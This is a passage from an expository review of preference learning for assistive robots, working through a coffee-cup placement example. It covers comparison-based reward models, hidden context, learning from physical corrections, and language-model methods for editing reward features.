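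The researchers tested this on a simulated robot arm carrying a block, a cup or a utensil. They compared it with networks that learned a shared representation from ordinary comparisons covering one to 50 different preferences. Each method first received 100 training questions if context affected one feature, or 300 if it affected three. The table shows how often the learned reward correctly ranked a pair of new states after five and ten further comparisons about a new preference.

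| Object carried | Features that context affects | After 5: calibrated / best alternative | After 10: calibrated / best alternative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cup | Laptop distance | 81.4% / 69.0% | 84.0% / 73.1% |
| Cup | All three | 80.7% / 71.4% | 82.4% / 72.6% |
| Block | Stove distance | 80.2% / 65.3% | 84.1% / 69.8% |
| Utensil | All three | 79.3% / 75.4% | 82.3% / 77.5% |

After five comparisons, the gap is largest in the block row and smallest in the utensil row. Forsey-Smerek and colleagues also report that their method matched the alternatives' accuracy with a tenth as many comparisons. These comparisons come on top of the first 100 or 300 questions, so someone who teaches one preference for one task would answer at least 105, far more than the ten or so that a person in a kitchen might tolerate. The initial questions become worthwhile when the robot reuses the calibrated features for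 other tasks or other people.

The simulated people also had exactly the kind of preferences that the method assumes, fixed weights on context-dependent features, which favours it. Where only one feature depended on context, the researchers specified which one for the method. Even so, some networks failed to learn that distance is irrelevant when the cup is empty or the stove is off, because the random questions sometimes missed the states that mattered.

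Twelve real people then taught the robot how far to stay from a person depending on a utensil's sharpness, and how far to stay from a stove depending on its heat. They rated, on a scale from 4 to 28, how well the result captured their preference. The average was 12.3 for the uncalibrated feature, 19.4 after 25 questions, 22.3 after 50 and 22.7 after 100. Fifty questions worked nearly as well as 100, at least with only a handful of utensils or stove settings.

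Someone has to supply the method's basic features, although a person can sometimes add a missing one in words. With suitable features, the method can handle even the toddler case. One feature could represent the drink being within the drinker's reach, and another its being within a child's reach. The second would be calibrated to 0 when no child is present or the drink is cold, so the person's weights would stay the same when the toddler arrived.

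### When the learner cannot see the child

Now suppose that the robot's cameras record the cup and the table but not who is in the chair. In 80% of scenes no child is present. In the other 20% a child is in the chair and the coffee is hot. The person values the two placements like this:

| Spot | No child (80% of scenes) | Child (20% of scenes) | Average value |
|---|---|---|---|
| B | 1 | −5 | −0.2 |
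| A | 0 | 1 | 0.2 |

If people always choose the better spot for the scene in front of them, they choose B four times out of five. The Bradley–Terry model therefore gives B a score log 4 = 1.39 higher than A's. But a robot that cannot see the chair would do better on average by always choosing A. More comparisons would only strengthen the evidence for ranking B above A. If people instead answered noisily, following Bradley–Terry within each scene with these values as scores, they would choose B 59% of the time, and B's score would still be 0.34 higher than A's.

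The comparisons would look the same if a scalded child counted as −1 or −500 instead of −5. At −1, B would average 0.6 and be the right choice. Because the same answers are compatible with opposite conclusions, no better method of fitting them could determine which option is right.

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, proved this in general. They define *hidden context* as anything that affects people's answers but doesn't reach the reward model. It includes facts only the person can see, the person's identity, and the standard they applied. In their hypothetical example, 80% of a college-advice chatbot's users come from high-income families and prefer not to read about grants for poorer students. The chatbot learns to mention the grants less, which helps most users slightly and harms a few badly.

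They also identified what the Bradley–Terry model learns instead of the average. It ranks options by their *Borda count*, named after an eighteenth-century voting rule. An option's Borda count is its average probability of winning against the options in the comparison pool. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, give a short proof. Where the loss is lowest, its slope with respect to each score is zero, which implies

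Borda(y) = average over z of σ(s(y) − s(z)).

The right-hand side rises with s(y), so a higher Borda count always means a higher score. The proof assumes unlimited data and a model that can score each option independently. With only A and B in the pool, the Borda count is a majority vote.

Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that the learned ranking still matches the ranking by average value if the hidden facts shift each option's value by independent random amounts from the same reasonably well-behaved distribution. A child in the chair breaks this condition by lowering the value of B by 6 and raising the value of A by 1.

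With more than two options, Borda count can miss the most valuable one in different ways. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues, 2025) describes one group of readers who love long summaries, another who love short ones and a third who mildly prefer medium ones. Borda count picks medium, although long and short both have higher average value. In an example from *The Limits of Preference Data for Post-Training* (2025), the learner can't tell three situations apart, and Borda count passes over the option with the highest total value because that option doesn't come first in any of them.

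The winner can also depend on which options people happened to compare. In another of Shirali and colleagues' examples, raising one option's share of the pool from 2% to 4% reverses the order of the other two. In 306 of the 1,519 survey questions they checked, changing these shares could alter the ranking, and in 136 it could change the top choice.

### What would let the robot choose correctly

The most direct remedy is to include the child's presence in the model's input. The model would then learn to choose B when the adult is alone and A when the toddler is there. The input may still leave it unclear who is in the chair, and then the right choice also depends on how much each outcome matters. If the probability of a child is q, B is worth 1 − 6q on average and A is worth q, so the robot should choose A whenever q exceeds one in seven. Noiseless comparisons don't reveal that threshold.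 A designer could ask the person about it directly, for example whether they would want B if there were a one-in-ten chance of a toddler climbing into the chair.

When designers don't know what is hidden, Siththaranjan and colleagues suggest learning a range of scores for each option instead of a single score. A wide range is a sign that something unseen affects the answers. They tested this on comparisons of chatbot responses, half judged for helpfulness and half for harmlessness, without telling the model which was which. One version of the method attributed 53% of the variation in scores to what the model could observe, compared with 89% when trained only on helpfulness judgements and 77% when trained only on harmlessness judgements.

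To be cautious, they then scored each answer near the bottom of its range. On prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving harmful answers, this cut how often another version preferred the harmful answer from 32.1% to 13.4%, without changing its 66.2% accuracy on helpfulness. The method could not resolve the cup example from comparisons of A and B alone, because an 80% win rate could come from either a small difference with a narrow range or a large difference with a wide one.

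Knowing which answers came from the same person or scene can provide some of the missing information. Shirali and colleagues proved that the ranking by average value cannot be recovered from anonymous single answers, but that pairs of answers from the same person allow a better approximation. The same idea works for scenes. If every scene were alike and people chose B 80% of the time because they answered inconsistently, two answers from one scene would agree 68% of the time. If the child explained the split, the two answers would always agree. Halpern and colleagues describe other sources of information, including asking people to choose the best of three options and recording how long they take to decide.

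### One model for everyone or one for each person

Pooling people's answers makes each person's identity a hidden context, but learning about everyone separately takes far more data per person. When asked how a utensil's sharpness should affect its distance from a person, six of the 12 people in Forsey-Smerek and colleagues' study gave the same general rule, that sharper utensils should be kept farther away. The other six gave five more specific versions. For the stove, seven people shared a general rule and the other five each had their own. One of those five wanted more distance as the stove got hotter, unless the robot was holding a spatula.

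A pooled model would therefore be a decent first guess for many people but wrong in its details for a good number. In *Assistive value alignment using in-situ naturalistic human behaviors*, Newman (2024) used a model trained on many users as the starting point for a simple personal model, which then adapted quickly to household arrangement tasks. On longer tasks, a simple model without that starting point failed to catch up within 20 episodes.

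Designers can also decide in advance which parts of the reward model people share. *Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment* (2026) describes low-rank reward modelling, in which everyone's answers train a small set of basic reward functions and each person is represented by a few weights on them. For cups, one function might favour convenience and another caution with liquids. If 500 people answered ten questions each, there would be 5,000 answers to train the shared functions, while a newcomer's ten answers would be needed only to estimate a few weights.

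Pooling does less damage when people agree. Halpern and colleagues note that a Bradley–Terry model that scores each option independently never reverses a preference everyone shares. This guarantee can fail for simpler models, such as the weighted sum in the cup example, because changing a weight to fit one comparison changes the scores of many other options. *Implicit Safety Alignment from Crowd Preferences* (2026) builds on the Borda result to analyse users who have different tastes but share a safety penalty, much as nearly everybody wants the cup away from the edge.

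Pooling people's judgments may do only modest harm even where they disagree. Shirali and colleagues simulated three types of user, who wanted long, short or medium-length chatbot answers. A reward model trained on the users' anonymous judgments agreed with the average of the three types on 89.6% of test pairs. One trained only on judgments that all three types shared reached 93.9%.

### Two people at one table

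Personal models don't determine where a robot should put a single pot of coffee when two people share the table. Suppose the spot beside the first person is worth 3 to them and 1 to the second person, while a spot in the middle is worth 2 to each. Both spots have an average value of 2, so averaging doesn't favour either. A robot that maximised the product of the two values, a rule known as Nash welfare, would choose the middle, where the product is 4 rather than 3. A robot that maximised the value for whoever was worse off would also choose the middle.

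Comparisons alone cannot support these more egalitarian rules, because adding a constant to all of one person's scores leaves that person's comparisons unchanged. If the robot adds 10 to all of the second person's scores, the products become 33 for the spot beside the first person and 24 for the middle, so the decision flips. The same shift doesn't change which spot has the highest average. Shirali and colleagues proved that, under mild assumptions, only a weighted sum of people's rewards gives an answer that doesn't depend on such arbitrary choices. To use another rule, the robot would need a common reference point, such as counting "keep holding the pot" as zero for both people.

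Someone still has to choose the weights in a weighted sum. Shirali and colleagues favour equal weights by default but regard the choice as a social and policy question, since there can be good reasons to give disadvantaged people more weight. Siththaranjan and colleagues point out that, under Borda count, people can also get a result they prefer by misreporting their preferences, for instance by ranking the other person's favourite spot last even though they find it tolerable.

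The toddler has no weight in any of these calculations, because toddlers don't answer comparison questions. The child's safety affects the learned measure only if the adults were thinking about the child when they answered.

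## Inferring preferences from corrections

Comparisons, marks and ratings all require somebody to stop and judge, but a person at a table will often correct a robot unprompted, just to get the cup into the right place. Suppose the robot is about to set the cup down at D, 8 cm from the laptop, and the person pushes its arm so that it puts the cup at B instead. The push is evidence that the person prefers B to D strongly enough to make pushing worth the effort.

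Most robots don't use physical corrections as evidence of what a person wants. Under impedance control, the most common approach, the arm gives way like a spring when somebody pushes it and returns to its planned path when they let go. Bajcsy, Losey and colleagues (2017) argued in *Learning Robot Objectives from Physical Human Interaction* that if a person has to push, the robot's measure of success is probably wrong. If the robot then returns to its old path, the person will have to push again.

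### A correction as a choice

Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, treat corrections, comparisons, demonstrations and even switching a robot off each as a choice from a set of options. They assume that people are *noisily rational*, meaning that people usually choose options with high scores but don't always choose the best one.

To apply the account, a designer has to specify what options the person had and what each one means for the robot's behaviour. For example, when someone presses the off switch, the robot stops where it is, whereas if they had left the switch alone, it would have carried on as planned. The press is therefore evidence that the person preferred the robot stopping to what it was about to do.

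If s(o) is the score of the behaviour that option o leads to, the probability that the person chooses o is

P(o) = exp(β s(o)) / (sum of exp(β s(o′)) over every option o′).

The number β measures how reliably the person picks high-scoring options. When β is 0 they choose at random, and when it is very large they nearly always choose the best option. With two options and β = 1, the choice model is the Bradley–Terry model.

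In the cup example, the person could leave the cup at D or push it to A, B or C. Each option's score uses the earlier weights of 1 for reach, −2 for the edge and −2 for the laptop, with 0.5 subtracted for the effort of a push. The scores are −1 for leaving the cup, −0.5 for A, 0.5 for B and −1.5 for C. With β = 1, the person pushes the cup to B with probability 58%.

If the person didn't care about reach, that probability would be 42%. The push is therefore weak evidence that reach matters. This evidence comes from the person's decision not to push the cup to A. Comparing only B and D would reveal nothing about reach, because both are within reach.

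But A is 92 cm from the person's hand, on the far side of the laptop, and a seated person may be unable to push the cup there. If A was never an option, the probability of choosing B is 74% whether or not the person cares about reach, so the push gives no evidence about whether they do. Jeon and colleagues point out this risk. Nobody observes the options a person had in mind, and a robot that gets them wrong may draw the wrong conclusion from a sensible push.

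### From a push to new weights

Bajcsy and colleagues needed a method fast enough to work while the person was still pushing. Their robot first estimates the path the person intended, by bending its planned path smoothly in the direction of the push. It then assumes that the intended path scores well, but that the person would rather not move the robot farther than necessary. After some approximations, the most probable weights follow a simple rule:

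new weights = old weights + step size × (features of the corrected attempt − features of the planned attempt).

This update is the same as the one for comparisons, but without the factor that made surprising answers count for more. The same correction always moves the weights by the same amount, and learning stops when the robot's plans no longer need correcting. The effort term disappears in the derivation because it doesn't depend on the weights, so a correction that took more effort counts no more than an easy one that led to the same path.

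Ten people tried the method on a real robot arm carrying a cup. The arm tilted the cup, carried it too high or took it over a laptop, and people had to push it towards a better path the researchers had shown them. With the learning robot, people pushed less hard and for less time than with impedance control, and the cup stayed closer to the desired path. On a scale from 1 to 7, they rated the robot's understanding of what they wanted at 5.1, compared with 1.7 for impedance control. They did not find the learning robot any more predictable. One participant said it sometimes seemed to "fall into another mode" if they pushed hard enough.

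### Learning things the person didn't mean

The yes-or-no features used so far oversimplify the push from D to B, because with them, the only change is that the cup is no longer near the laptop. The push moved the cup 17 cm farther from the laptop, but also 3.5 cm farther from the hand and 5 cm closer to the edge.

Suppose the robot starts with a weight of −1 for each centimetre from the hand, 1 for each centimetre from the edge and 0 for the laptop, and uses a step size of 0.05. The full update changes all three weights:

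- hand: −1 + 0.05 × 3.5 = −0.83
- edge: 1 − 0.05 × 5 = 0.75
- laptop: 0 + 0.05 × 17 = 0.85

The person only wanted the cup away from the laptop, but the robot has also lowered the weights it gives to reach and the edge. If the edge weight had started at 0, it would now be −0.25, and the robot would prefer to put cups near the edge.

*Physical Interaction as Communication* (Losey, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2021) describes a remedy the same team introduced in 2018. The robot assumes the person meant to change one feature at a time, picks the feature that changed most, and updates only that feature's weight. Here it picks the laptop, and the other weights stay at −1 and 1. The table shows how the robot would score the four spots.

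| Spot | Before the push | After the full update | After updating one feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | −76.9 | −37.5 | −49.7 |
| B | −8.5 | 12.3 | 12.7 |
| C | −20.5 | 15.1 | 11.9 |
| D | −0.1 | 4.5 | 6.7 |

After the full update, the robot would put the next cup at C, where a sleeve might catch it. If the person then pushed that cup from C to B, another full update would make the robot choose D again. Smaller steps would reduce these swings, but the person would have to push more often. After the one-feature update, the robot would choose B, but only narrowly.

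In a simulation by Losey and colleagues, a simulated person tried to lower the cup but also tended to pull it towards their body. They had to correct the robot during an average of 5.24 time steps with the full update and 3.56 with the one-feature update. Much of the extra correction was to undo what the robot had learned by accident. When the simulated person pushed perfectly, the two methods did equally well.

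The one-feature rule fails when the feature that changes most is not the one the person cared about. Suppose the robot is about to put the cup at (115, 40), 5 cm from the right-hand edge. The person is worried about the edge and pulls the cup to (100, 25). This moves the cup 15 cm further from the edge but 21 cm closer to the hand, so the robot learns about reach and nothing about the edge. The rule also depends on how the designer scales the features. Centimetres of height and degrees of tilt can't be compared directly, so Losey and colleagues first put the features on a common scale.

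Twelve people tried both methods on a real robot arm. When the robot carried the cup both too high and at the wrong angle, the one-feature method learned better weights. When only the height was wrong, it was better at leaving the angle alone but worse at learning the right height. It may have learned the height less well because a clumsy downward push can change the angle more than the height, so the robot treats the push as a correction to the angle. On both tasks, the one-feature method moved the weights in the wrong direction less often, but people did not spend significantly less time or force on their corrections.

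Neither method can learn about anything outside its features. *Learning under Misspecified Objective Spaces* (Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2018) uses the person's effort to detect such cases. If an easier push would have changed the features by the same amount, the person probably meant something else, or perhaps nothing. Suppose the person moves the cup 34 cm, from D to (95, 60), which puts it 29 cm from the laptop. A 21 cm push straight to the right would have put it at the same distance from the laptop. The person may have been clearing a space for a notebook, and the robot should learn little about the laptop from that correction.

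### When people step in

The person also chose when to push. They let the robot pick up the cup and carry it across the table, and pushed only when it began to lower the cup beside the laptop. This suggests something about those last few moments bothered them.

Wang, Wang and Fitzgerald (2026), in *Enhancing Goal Inference via Correction Timing*, trained a model to predict when people would correct a robot arm, then used it to infer where they wanted the arm to go. Timing helped when the robot had data only from the start of a correction (where the person took hold of the gripper and which way they first moved it). It added little once the robot had data on where the person let go. Timing is therefore most useful for a robot designed to respond during a correction.

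In a later paper, *Learning from Human Corrections through Temporal Preferences*, Wang and Fitzgerald (2026) turn both the timing and the content of a correction into preferences. They used 876 corrections by 120 people, who had supervised a real robot arm as it picked up objects and put them down. They tried four ways of extracting preferences:

- The corrected path as a whole is better than the rest of the planned path.
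- The corrected path is better than the planned one at each of 30 matching points.
- Before the person steps in, each moment is worse than the one before it.
- Before the person steps in, things get better up to some peak and then get worse.

The last two use only what happened before the intervention. For each set of preferences, the researchers trained a network to score the robot's behaviour and tested it in two ways. In goal inference, the network assigned probabilities to a grid of possible goals, and the researchers measured the divergence of these probabilities from a target centred on the true goal, where 0 is perfect. In forecasting, a second network used the first network's scores to predict how many seconds remained before the person would step in. The table gives average results from the runs the researchers used to choose their settings.

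| Preferences | Goal inference (divergence) | Forecasting (error in seconds) |
|---|---|---|
| Corrected path better as a whole | 0.703 | 1.12 |
| Corrected path better at each point | 0.073 | 1.18 |
| Steady decline before the intervention | 0.159 | 0.94 |
| Peak, then decline | 0.239 | 1.11 |

The way people corrected the robot was the best evidence of their goal, while the decline beforehand best predicted when they would step in. A method combining the two best methods did well on both tests, but it was not significantly better than the point-by-point method at finding goals or than the steady-decline method at predicting when people would step in. The steady-decline method did fairly well on both tests without using the corrected path.

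The order of events also mattered, since forecasts got worse for five of the six models when the researchers shuffled the scores leading up to each intervention. The results held up fairly well for people whose corrections were not in the training data. That suggests people step in for similar reasons, but it doesn't show that they share preferences, because everyone was helping the robot with tasks whose goals the researchers had set. The training also used those true goals. Wang and Fitzgerald have not yet used the learned scores to control a robot, so it is unknown whether doing so would lead to fewer corrections.

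*Q-OIL* (Teegavarapu, Poddar and colleagues, 2026) tested assumptions about why people step in by having eight people supervise a simulated robot as it learned three tasks. People tended to step in after the robot had made no progress for a while or had gone backwards. The quality of the robot's current action was nearly the same whether they stepped in or not, whereas many simulated supervisors are programmed to step in whenever that action is much worse than the best one.

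The corrections were also worse than the same kind of action in a full demonstration, and the fully trained robot's own choices in those situations were generally at least as good as the person's. Sometimes the person had a different approach in mind, such as gripping an object from the left when the robot had learned to grip it from the right. Teegavarapu and colleagues therefore have the robot treat a correction as a hint about what to try, by adding a bonus to its reward for the corrected steps. The robot learned faster than robots that used several competing methods.

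They measured quality by whether the task got done, which is a version of literal completion. A person who takes the cup the long way round to keep it away from the laptop would look inefficient by that measure. Even so, the finding is a reason not to assume the person wanted every detail of a correction.

### What silence means

Suppose the robot sets the cup down at D and the person does nothing. They may be happy with D, absorbed in their work, or unwilling to reach over and move the cup. We can use the noisily rational account to work out how much the robot should learn in each case, because doing nothing was one of the person's options.

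Let the robot start with a 50% belief that the person cares about the laptop. If they do, moving the cup from D to B is worth 2 to them, and if they don't, it is worth nothing. Suppose the person steps in with probability

chance of noticing × σ(gain − effort).

| Situation | Steps in if they care | Steps in if they don't | Belief that they care, after silence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Watching, effort 1 | 73% | 27% | 27% |
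| Watching half the time, effort 1 | 37% | 13% | 42% |
| Watching, but hands full (effort 4) | 12% | 2% | 47% |

Silence is decent evidence that D is fine in the first row, but almost worthless as evidence in the third, where the person would probably not have pushed either way. A push would be more convincing in the third row, raising the belief to 87%, compared with 73% in the first. A robot using Bajcsy and colleagues' update would miss this difference.

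*MILE* (Korkmaz and Bıyık, 2025) points out that people usually have to step in before they see what the robot will do, so their decision also depends on what they expect it to do. If the person assumes that the robot will swerve past the laptop and put the cup at B, their silence during the approach is not evidence for D. Expectations can also prompt people to step in. Wang and colleagues report from earlier work that people stepped in sooner, and sometimes unnecessarily, with robots that seemed more competent.

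Even when a person is paying attention and doesn't correct the robot, the robot can infer only that what it did was tolerable. Many placements would have drawn no correction, and the person may like some of them much more than others. *The Geometry of Learning to Avoid Interventions* (2026) argues that training a robot to avoid corrections narrows down the acceptable behaviours but may not identify the one that people want. In one of its examples, a method that only avoids interventions settles on a behaviour that fails to complete the task. Similarly, a robot that held a cup of coffee at a safe distance from everything could avoid many pushes for a while without delivering the coffee.

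A correction can also come late. The person may finish typing a paragraph, notice the cup at D and move it to B without thinking. Li, Jiao and colleagues count such everyday adjustments as feedback, including subconscious ones (*In-situ Value-aligned Human-Robot Interactions with Physical Constraints*). A robot that watches for them needs to guess less about what the first few minutes of silence meant. But it then has to decide whether the person moved the cup because D was wrong or because they had finished drinking.

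### Why behaviour alone is not enough

All these methods assume that people mostly act in ways that get them what they want. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, concluded that without this assumption a learner could work out nothing about what people want, even with an exact description of what they would do in every situation.

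They describe a person by a reward function R, which represents what the person wants, and a planner p, which turns wants into actions. The planner includes all the person's skill, biases and mistakes. An observer sees only the resulting behaviour,

π = p(R),

and has to split it into the two parts. For any behaviour and any reward function, there is a planner that connects them. The proof takes one line: choose a planner that ignores the reward and always produces that behaviour.

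Suppose the person pushes every cup away from the laptop. Here are three explanations:

| What the person wants | How they act |
|---|---|
| Cups away from the laptop | They do what gets them what they want |
| Nothing in particular | They push cups away from laptops regardless |
| Cups next to the laptop | They always do the opposite of what would get them what they want |

All three explanations predict exactly the same pushes, so seeing more pushes won't show which one is right. But a robot that accepted the third explanation would put the next cup against the keyboard. Building on an earlier theorem, Armstrong and Mindermann show that whatever the robot does, its loss would be at least half the largest possible under some reward function that the evidence can't rule out.

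Armstrong and Mindermann's main result is that a learner can't rule out the last two explanations, absurd as they seem, by preferring simpler ones. They measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes both the planner and the reward. "Wants nothing, and just behaves like this" takes little more code than a description of the behaviour itself. The third explanation is the first with two minus signs added, one to the reward and one to the planner, so it is almost as simple.

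The explanation that people would consider reasonable is probably more complicated than the empty ones, because it has to state how far each bias distorts each decision. For example, irrelevant numbers affect what people will pay for goods, and the effect seems to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. Armstrong and Mindermann argue informally that the reasonable explanation is more complicated, and they present this as a conjecture. The result about the minus signs doesn't depend on it, but does assume a programming language in which adding them takes little code.

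The person at the laptop is more likely to be making a mistake than to want the opposite of everything they do. Suppose they keep pushing a sealed travel mug away from the laptop. They may want a clear space around it whatever the cup contains, or they may not have noticed the lid. If they always leave their own cups at C and knock one over every week, a learner that assumes people are noisily rational would conclude that they like cups near the edge, when they may just be bad at judging the risk. Repeating the mistake makes the inference worse, because the learner treats consistency as a sign of a strong preference.

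### Assumptions that would settle it

Armstrong and Mindermann don't think the problem is hopeless. People often agree about what someone wants and when that person has made a mistake, so they must share some assumptions that they didn't get from observing behaviour alone. Armstrong and Mindermann call these normative assumptions, and hope that a few simple ones would let a learner infer the rest from data.

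Noisy rationality is one such assumption. It rules out the possibility that a person does the opposite of what they want, and it lets the robot estimate the weights if the features are suitable and the choices are varied. But it also leads the robot to treat every systematic mistake as a preference. Evans and colleagues, whose work Armstrong and Mindermann describe, instead assumed particular mistakes. They built learners that infer a person's preferences while also looking for short-sighted planning or excessive discounting of the future, but this works only for mistakes that somebody has thought of.

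Another option is to learn how people act when their goal is known, and then apply that knowledge to cases where it isn't. The corrections in Wang and Fitzgerald's study suit this approach because the researchers knew where each object was supposed to go. The approach assumes that the participants were trying to reach the goal they had been given, and that people make the same kinds of mistakes when they pursue their own goals.

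Knowing how a person reached a decision can also help. In Armstrong and Mindermann's example, Alice is playing poker against Bob and calls. She may want his money and have worked out that her hand is probably better. Or she may want to flatter him by letting him win, and have guessed from his confidence that his hand is better. The call fits both goals, though they are opposites. An observer who could see that Alice was calculating odds, and not studying Bob, could tell that she wanted the money, but only if they interpreted the steps in her reasoning correctly.

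A designer can check some of these assumptions by testing the model where there is independent evidence of what people want. One way is to give participants a goal, hide it from the robot and see whether the robot infers it from their corrections. The test should include cases where people are likely to make mistakes, such as a mug whose lid is hard to see. Measuring how well the model predicts corrections isn't enough, because all three explanations of the pushes predict them equally well. Prediction can still expose a bad model of how people act, as when Teegavarapu and colleagues found that real people don't step in over single poor actions.

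The robot's simplest check for a mistaken belief is to show the person at the table that the travel mug is sealed. If they then stop pushing it away, they were probably trying to protect the laptop from a spill. If they keep pushing it away, they probably want the space.

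## Finding the reason behind a correction

Showing the person that the travel mug is sealed can reveal whether they were worried about a spill, but not what they wanted to protect from it. When the person pushes an open cup of coffee from D to B, they may want to protect this laptop, all electronics, or anything that water would damage. Or they may just want room to work. Each of these reasons explains the push, but they lead to different behaviour later.

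Suppose the robot is about to put something down 8 cm from another object. The table below shows whether each rule would make the robot choose a different spot. The phone and the letter in the table are well away from the laptop.

| Rule behind the push | Open coffee beside a phone | Open coffee beside a handwritten letter | Pot of pens beside the laptop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep drinks away from this laptop | No | No | No |
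| Keep drinks away from electronics | Yes | No | No |
| Keep drinks away from anything water would damage | Yes | Yes | No |
| Keep the space around the laptop clear | No | No | Yes |

The three rules about drinks are based on the same concern at different levels of generality, while the last is based on a different one. The robot will not learn which rule the person has in mind, no matter how many times they push coffee away from the same laptop.

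### Three ways the features can be wrong

A reward model can represent a reason only if its features express that reason. *Flexible Language-Guided Representation Editing for Adaptive Robot Behavior* (2026), a paper from MIT and New York University, describes three ways a robot's features can fall short.

The robot may lack a feature it needs to explain the correction. If it measures only reach and distance from the edge, it cannot tell B from D, so it cannot explain the push. Irrelevant features can also mislead it. If a wooden bowl happened to be next to the laptop, a robot that measures distance to the bowl might learn to avoid bowls.

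Finally, a feature may be too narrow. Suppose the person cares about all electronics, but the robot measures only distance to the laptop. If a phone takes the laptop's place, the robot gives D a score of 1, the same as B, instead of −1. The robot's weight for the laptop is correct, but the feature doesn't cover the phone.

### Editing the features from a remark

The paper's system, FLEX, uses a language model to repair all three faults when the person comments on what the robot did. Demonstrations then set the weights, because "Don't spill coffee on my laptop!" conveys what matters but not how much. FLEX makes its edits in a fixed order:

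1. **Add.** The language model judges whether the existing features cover the remark. If they don't, it names one new feature and writes code to measure it.
2. **Generalise.** The model states the purpose of the remark in a sentence or two, then broadens any feature that the purpose applies to more widely.
3. **Mask.** The model considers each feature in turn and removes those the robot doesn't need.

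To generalise, the model picks from a list of properties for each object. In the coffee task, the laptop's list includes "rectangular", "metal" and "electronic", and the phone's includes "lightweight", "metal" and "electronic". Broadening "laptop" to either "metal" or "electronic" would protect the phone, but "metal" would also keep coffee away from forks, so the model has to use common sense to choose "electronic". It could not choose "anything water would damage" unless somebody had listed such a property.

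The developers compared FLEX with three alternatives. ALGAE only adds features. MFE starts with a long list and removes what seems irrelevant. USF asks the language model for a complete new list in one request. All four used GPT-4o.

The first test used seven scenarios in a nine-by-nine grid, each requiring a different combination of edits to the robot's features. In one, the robot starts with features for its distance to the goal and to a fridge, and is told "Don't burn yourself on the stove." It should add a feature for the stove, broaden it to all heat sources so that it also avoids a kettle, and drop the fridge feature. The table gives the average reward, where 1 is the best possible behaviour and 0 the worst.

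| Edits needed | ALGAE | MFE | USF | FLEX |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Add | 1.00 | 0.95 | 0.64 | 1.00 |
| Generalise | 0.59 | 0.70 | 0.72 | 0.91 |
| Mask | 0.95 | 1.00 | 0.90 | 1.00 |
| Add and generalise | 0.77 | 0.75 | 0.80 | 1.00 |
| Add and mask | 0.59 | 0.43 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| Generalise and mask | 0.63 | 0.67 | 0.78 | 1.00 |
| All three | 0.69 | 0.83 | 0.78 | 0.99 |

ALGAE and MFE were bound to struggle in scenarios that required edits they cannot make. USF is a fairer comparison because it could have made all the required edits, and its uneven results suggest that splitting the job into steps helps. Splitting might help a newer language model less. In a separate check of 105 trials per operation, the model made the wrong edit in 8.6% of trials for adding, 5.7% for generalising and 3.8% for masking.

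The developers then simulated a robot arm carrying coffee past electronics, a lit candle past flammable objects, or a bowling ball past fragile ones. Each task had five stages, and the robot kept its edited features from one stage to the next. In the coffee task, the user first mistakenly tells the robot to go near a bowl, then asks it to protect the laptop, and later tells it to ignore the bowl. In the fourth stage, a phone overlaps the laptop, so even a robot whose only rule is about laptops avoids both, and the user is satisfied. In the fifth stage, the laptop is gone, and that robot would carry coffee over the phone.

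FLEX learned the intended reward after one or two corrections and continued to do well in every stage, so it must have been generalising before anyone mentioned the phone. The other methods got worse as corrections accumulated, because they picked up irrelevant features and overfitted to the latest scene.

Twelve people then typed five corrections for each of three methods while watching a simulated arm. They rated FLEX significantly higher than ALGAE on task performance, understanding what they wanted, and avoiding unintended changes. They rated it significantly higher than MFE only on understanding. They did not rate FLEX as significantly easier to use than either method.

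### Inferring a purpose from what people prefer

A person may correct the robot without saying anything. *GIFT* (Amin, Dennler and Bobu, 2026) uses a language model to infer the reason for the correction by comparing a movement the person prefers with one the robot would make by default, such as the shortest path. The model reads how each feature changes during the two movements and proposes three possible motives, in order of likelihood. If the person's path takes coffee around a laptop and the default path goes over it, the model might propose that the person wants to keep liquids away from water-sensitive electronics.

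When new objects appear, GIFT keeps the same reward model and uses a language model to check whether each object plays the same role as one from training, given the inferred purpose. A tablet might count as a laptop, so the robot scores a cup near the tablet as if it were near the laptop. An object with no relevant role counts as a distractor.

The purpose matters because objects can be alike in many ways. If someone packs a paintbrush for an art class, a system that compares words may also pack a toothbrush, and one that compares images may pack a dish scrubber. GIFT can pack modelling clay because it uses the person's purpose, which is to bring art supplies. If the person wanted only painting supplies, it should leave out the clay and pack the watercolours.

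Amin and colleagues tested GIFT on four simulated tasks in which the robot carried a mug, swept items away from a spill, packed a backpack or put things in a drawer. More than 50 of the objects were new to the robot. They measured how often the reward model correctly identified which of two movements the person would prefer, using 250 pairs per scene. GIFT beat the next best method by 20% on the backpack and drawer tasks and by 7% on the other two. The other methods compared images, compared words, or used a language model without an inferred purpose. General common sense was not enough for that language model, which often missed relevant objects.

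Amin and colleagues also give a formula that limits how much substituting familiar objects can distort the score of a new movement. If K is the similarity between a new state and its familiar counterpart, from 0 to 1, then

error ≤ L × (sum of 1 − K over the movement),

where L limits how sharply the reward can change between similar states. But K measures similarity under the inferred purpose. If the purpose is wrong, every K could be 1 and the limit on the error 0, while the robot still does something the person dislikes.

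### Combining a push with words

People often push and speak at the same time. "Stay away!" doesn't specify what to stay away from, and the push from D to B changes several distances at once. *QuickLAP* (Abi Nader, Lee and colleagues, 2026) uses the remark and the push to interpret each other. One language model takes in the remark and how the push changed the features, then marks which features the person probably meant. A second proposes how much to change each one's weight and how confident to be in that change.

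Rearranged slightly, the update for each feature is

new weight = old weight + (1 − κ) × (change from the push) + κ × (change from the words).

The number κ lies between 0 and 1 and rises with the model's confidence in the words. If the model marks a feature as irrelevant and proposes no change, the rule keeps that feature's weight almost fixed, regardless of the push.

On its own, the push from D to B would raise the laptop weight by 0.85 but also reduce the importance of reach and the edge. Suppose the person also says "keep it away from my laptop", the model proposes an increase of 0.75, and κ is 0.5. The laptop weight then rises by 0.80, the other weights stay almost the same, and the robot prefers B. If the person only says "careful!", the model might mark all three features, propose no changes of its own and set κ to 0.1. The robot would then learn mostly from the push, including its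 side effects, and would put the next cup at C, by the front edge.

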